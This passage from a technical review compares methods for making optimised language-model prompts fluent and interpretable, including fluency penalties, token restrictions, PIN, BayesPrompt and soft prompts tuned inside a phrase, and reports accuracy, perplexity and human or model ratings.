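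Requiring fluency also does not always cause the ten-point loss shown in the table. Patel and colleagues say they penalised perplexity itself, whereas FluentPrompt penalises its logarithm. With their penalty at a weight of 0.01, a prompt with a perplexity of 250,000 loses 2,500 points and one with a perplexity of 100 loses one point, so differences in accuracy hardly matter until the prompt is already fairly probable. In a second task, rewriting reviews in another style, they report that a moderate penalty lowered the content score by only about 10%. With a weight of 1, the policy optimised for low perplexity and made no progress on the task.

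### Does the penalty make a prompt more informative?

A more direct test is to hide a fluent prompt and see whether a search can recover it. *Prompts have evil twins* reports this test on 100 instructions with Vicuna-7B, a chat model. The model generated 100 documents from each instruction. The researchers then used GCG, the token-swapping search, to look for a prompt that made those documents as probable as possible, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs under the original and recovered prompts.

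The best searches began with GPT-4's guess at the instruction and then changed its tokens. Adding a fluency penalty produced fewer strange tokens but usually worse matches. The penalised prompt matched the original's behaviour better than the unpenalised one in only 30 of the 100 cases. (The published formula for the penalty rewards improbable prompts, but this must be a misprint, because the penalised prompts were more fluent.)

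The hidden instruction is fluent and has a divergence of exactly 0, so a perfect readable answer exists in every case, and the poor result here cannot be due to fluent text itself. The search failed to find that answer, and the fluency penalty made its results worse. This may be because GCG changes one token at a time, and most routes from one sentence to another pass through ungrammatical strings, which the penalty discourages. The researchers did not test this explanation.

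Removing the roughly 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens that did not appear in a collection of English text reduced the number of special characters but had no significant effect on the match. This restriction still allows every English instruction and lets the search pass through improbable strings.

Readable text can also be a poor substitute for the original prompt, even when it has nearly the same meaning. One hidden prompt asked for an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. GPT-4's guess, "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", had a divergence of 14.0, while a garbled string containing "problem", "vil cause" and "AI" had a divergence of 4.3. The guess asks for a list of issues rather than an opinion, and such differences in wording affect what the model writes.

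Gibberish prompts tend to be fragile. When the researchers replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the output generally changed more for the garbled prompts than for the originals. Even tokens that looked meaningless affected the output. Wen and colleagues found that PEZ prompts transferred somewhat better with a fluency penalty, possibly for a related reason.

Cardoso and colleagues used human raters to test whether a fluency penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. They were searching for text that strongly activates a chosen direction in Gemma 2 2B, so a prompt is interpretable if a reader can tell from it what the direction responds to. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored prompts for 60 directions on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples).

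GCG with a fluency penalty got about the same ratings as GCG without one. Stronger penalties lowered the activation the search reached, which counts against the idea that fluency helps a search avoid dead ends. Without any penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. Prompts that activated a direction more strongly than any example in the reference data were nearly always interpretable, even though the search did not reward fluency.

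ADAPT got significantly higher ratings than either version of GCG. It does use a fluency penalty, but the penalty grows during the run:

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid))),

where t is the current step, t_mid the step at which the penalty grows fastest, and s how abruptly it does so. The early search is therefore almost free of the penalty. ADAPT also proposes tokens differently from GCG and reaches higher activations. Cardoso and colleagues did not separate these influences, but the correlation suggests that a better search accounts for much of the gain.

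### Limiting the choice of tokens

With a fluency penalty, the search can still accept a less fluent prompt if it scores well enough. Restricting the policy prevents this trade-off because the policy can't choose tokens that the designer has ruled out. Deng and colleagues used such a restriction to produce readable RLPrompt prompts for changing the sentiment of reviews with GPT-2 XL.

The restriction cut the prompts' average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4 out of 100. The paper also calls the combined scores for content, style and fluency "much lower" than the unrestricted prompts' scores of 61.4 and 84.7 on its two measures. One of the fluent prompts for making reviews positive was "I love my life (", which sets a cheerful tone but contains no instruction to keep the review's content.

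The content scores of other prompts help to separate the cost of fluency from a failed search.

| Prompt for GPT-2 XL | Content preserved |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4 |
| Five random tokens | 39.6 |
| RLPrompt, restricted to fluent text | 52.4 |
| Human-written (average of three) | 64.2 |
| RLPrompt, unrestricted | 72.1 |

Human-written prompts are also readable, yet they preserved 12 points more content than RLPrompt's fluent prompts, so readability alone does not explain most of the 20-point loss. The five-token limit may explain some of it, since a human-written instruction can be longer. The best gibberish prompt still preserved 8 points more content than the average human-written prompt, and no experiment in the paper shows whether a better sentence could close that gap.

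*Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLPrompt produces gibberish partly because of a flaw in how it learns. Its policy must estimate a value for every possible next token, which is 50,272 values for OPT-125M, the model used in the paper to write prompts. But the trainable network outputs only 768 numbers, which a fixed matrix converts into all the values, so in general the estimates cannot all be correct at once.

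Training concentrates on the tokens that the policy chooses often, so its value estimates are less accurate for rare tokens. Some rare tokens get values that are much too high, and the policy wastes trials on them. RLPrompt also uses softmax, which gives every token some chance of being chosen. If one token has a value of 1 and the other 50,271 have a value of 0, a softmax policy with α = 1 picks the good token about once in 18,500 draws.

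Their method, PIN, replaces the usual entropy bonus with one called sparse Tsallis entropy. The best policy then gives a token z the probability

π(z) = max(Q(z)/α − τ, 0),

where Q(z) is the token's estimated value and τ is the threshold that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Every token below the threshold has a probability of exactly 0. In the example above, τ is 0 and the policy always picks the good token. A larger α keeps more tokens in play.

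PIN also limits each position to the 10,000 tokens most likely to come next according to OPT-125M, given the prompt so far, which removes about 80% of the vocabulary. This filter is much looser than requiring fluent text, since a sentence that used the 10,000th most likely token at every position would pass it but be gibberish.

With RoBERTa-large as the frozen model and 16 training examples per class, PIN averaged 82.8% on seven classification tasks and RLPrompt 81.6%. PIN did better on six of the tasks, by up to 5 points (on AG News), and needed fewer trials. Restricting the available tokens can thus raise the score when the removed tokens were mostly hindering the search. Keeping too few tokens lowered the score because the filter then excluded useful ones. Choi and colleagues got their best results when they kept 10,000 to 20,000 tokens.

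The evidence that PIN's prompts are more readable is weaker. Choi and colleagues had the image-and-text model GPT-4V rate the interpretability of prompts for 30 target pictures from 1 to 5. On the three picture collections, PIN's average ratings were between 2.3 and 3.6, and PEZ's were between 1.7 and 2.1. RLPrompt's prompts all got a 1. No people rated the prompts, and Choi and colleagues say PIN does not guarantee grammatical sentences.

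A more natural prompt does not guarantee more natural output. When the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model rewrote reviews, the rewrites kept more of the content and matched the target style better with PIN's prompts than with RLPrompt's. But their fluency score, which was not part of the reward, was lower with PIN (84.9) than with RLPrompt (89.2), as the reward covered only content and style.

### Sampling from a prior over text

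The weight of a fluency penalty is usually a matter of trial and error, but Bayes' rule supplies one. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BAYESPROMPT*, set out to recover a question q from its answer a. They write the probability of a question as

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) P(q).

One argument is that searches end in gibberish because they maximise only P(a | q), the probability that the model gives the answer when asked the question, and a vast number of strings can make that probability high. These searches leave out the prior, P(q), which is the probability of the question as a piece of text.

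With a single answer, the log-likelihood and the log-prior count equally. If one prompt must fit n labelled examples, there are n likelihoods but still only one prior, so the log-prior gets a weight of 1/n relative to the average log-likelihood. FluentPrompt's weight of 0.003 would be right for about 330 examples.

The prior easily outweighs a small gain in the probability of the answer. Suppose a sensible question has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ as text and gets the right answer half the time, while a garbled string has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and gets it 99% of the time. The product of the two probabilities is about 5 × 10²⁴ times as large for the sensible question.

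But adding the prior to the objective was not enough to make GCG's prompts fluent. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG on this objective for 371 trivia questions, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that they had fine-tuned on such questions. Starting from random tokens, GCG still produced gibberish such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for the answer "Roger Federer". Its prompts made the answers about as probable as the original questions did but were much less probable as text, so the search had missed questions that scored better on its own objective.

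BayesPrompt changes the search in two ways. It starts from a readable question, written by a second model that the researchers trained to read text backwards and generate a question from an answer. It then uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeats these steps:

1. Propose an edit that replaces, inserts or deletes a token, drawing new tokens from those that a language model considers likely at that position.
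2. Calculate how the edit changes P(a | q) P(q), and correct for any difference between the chance of proposing the edit and the chance of proposing its reverse.
3. Accept the edit if the corrected ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.

If an edit and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, an edit that cuts the product to a quarter has a 25% chance of being accepted. The search can therefore pass through a worse question on the way to a better one, which is difficult for GCG because it favors the best candidate. If the search runs long enough, it visits each question in proportion to P(q | a), so it can also find many different questions for one answer.

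BayesPrompt's questions were much more fluent than those from GCG or PEZ, although they made the answer slightly less probable than the original questions did. A language model judge found BayesPrompt's question and answer the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. But the other methods in this comparison started from random tokens. When GCG started from the backward model's questions and used the same objective, it came close to BayesPrompt in both fluency and answer probability. BayesPrompt accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits late in the run, so much of its readability probably comes from the starting question.

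Some of the resulting prompts read like questions but don't make much sense. For "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion", whose answer was Sebastian Vettel, BayesPrompt found "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today". The paper lists "Lewis Hamilton" as the answer to this prompt, so the model apparently no longer answered correctly.

### Putting soft vectors inside a sentence

Fluency can also come from the text around a prompt. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tuned soft vectors to fill a gap in a short phrase. The phrase changed at random during tuning and was sometimes left out, so the vectors had to work in every setting. The phrase gives the model a familiar grammatical context in which to process the vectors, but it does not restrict them, and they still match no token.

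Tuning inside a phrase brought Gemma's activations closer to those the sparse autoencoder had learned from text, and Gemma also described the vectors better. When asked about an ordinary soft prompt tuned to make it concise, Gemma gave answers that included "Rewrite." For the vectors tuned inside a phrase, it answered "Be concise.", the exact instruction they had been tuned to imitate. An ordinary soft prompt for Spanish replies made Gemma write its descriptions in Spanish, but it described the version tuned inside a phrase as "Speak in Spanish."

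A soft prompt can resemble text by this measure without affecting the model as the instruction does. The author used the autoencoder to list the features, or recognisable elements, that were active in the middle of the network. The table shows how many of the target's features each soft prompt shared.

| Target behaviour | Features active for the target | Shared by ordinary soft prompt | Shared by soft prompt in a phrase |
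|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Answers in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary style | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The phrase increased the overlap in every case, but even the concise prompt shared only 7% of the instruction's features while closing nearly all of the gap in behaviour. The baseline for normal activations was also a string of random tokens, so activations close to it may be typical of real tokens but not of sentences.

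For the literary style, which did not come from an instruction, the phrase made the soft prompt less effective. But tuning the soft prompt inside a phrase seemed to prevent the repetition that the ordinary one caused ("a scrim of grey, a scrim of wet, a scrim of bone"), at least in the example shown.

The model's descriptions of the literary prompt were fluent but less trustworthy. They included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which names a real novelist, and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", which names someone the model seems to have made up. The author did not report using either description as a prompt, so it is unclear whether either would produce the same style.
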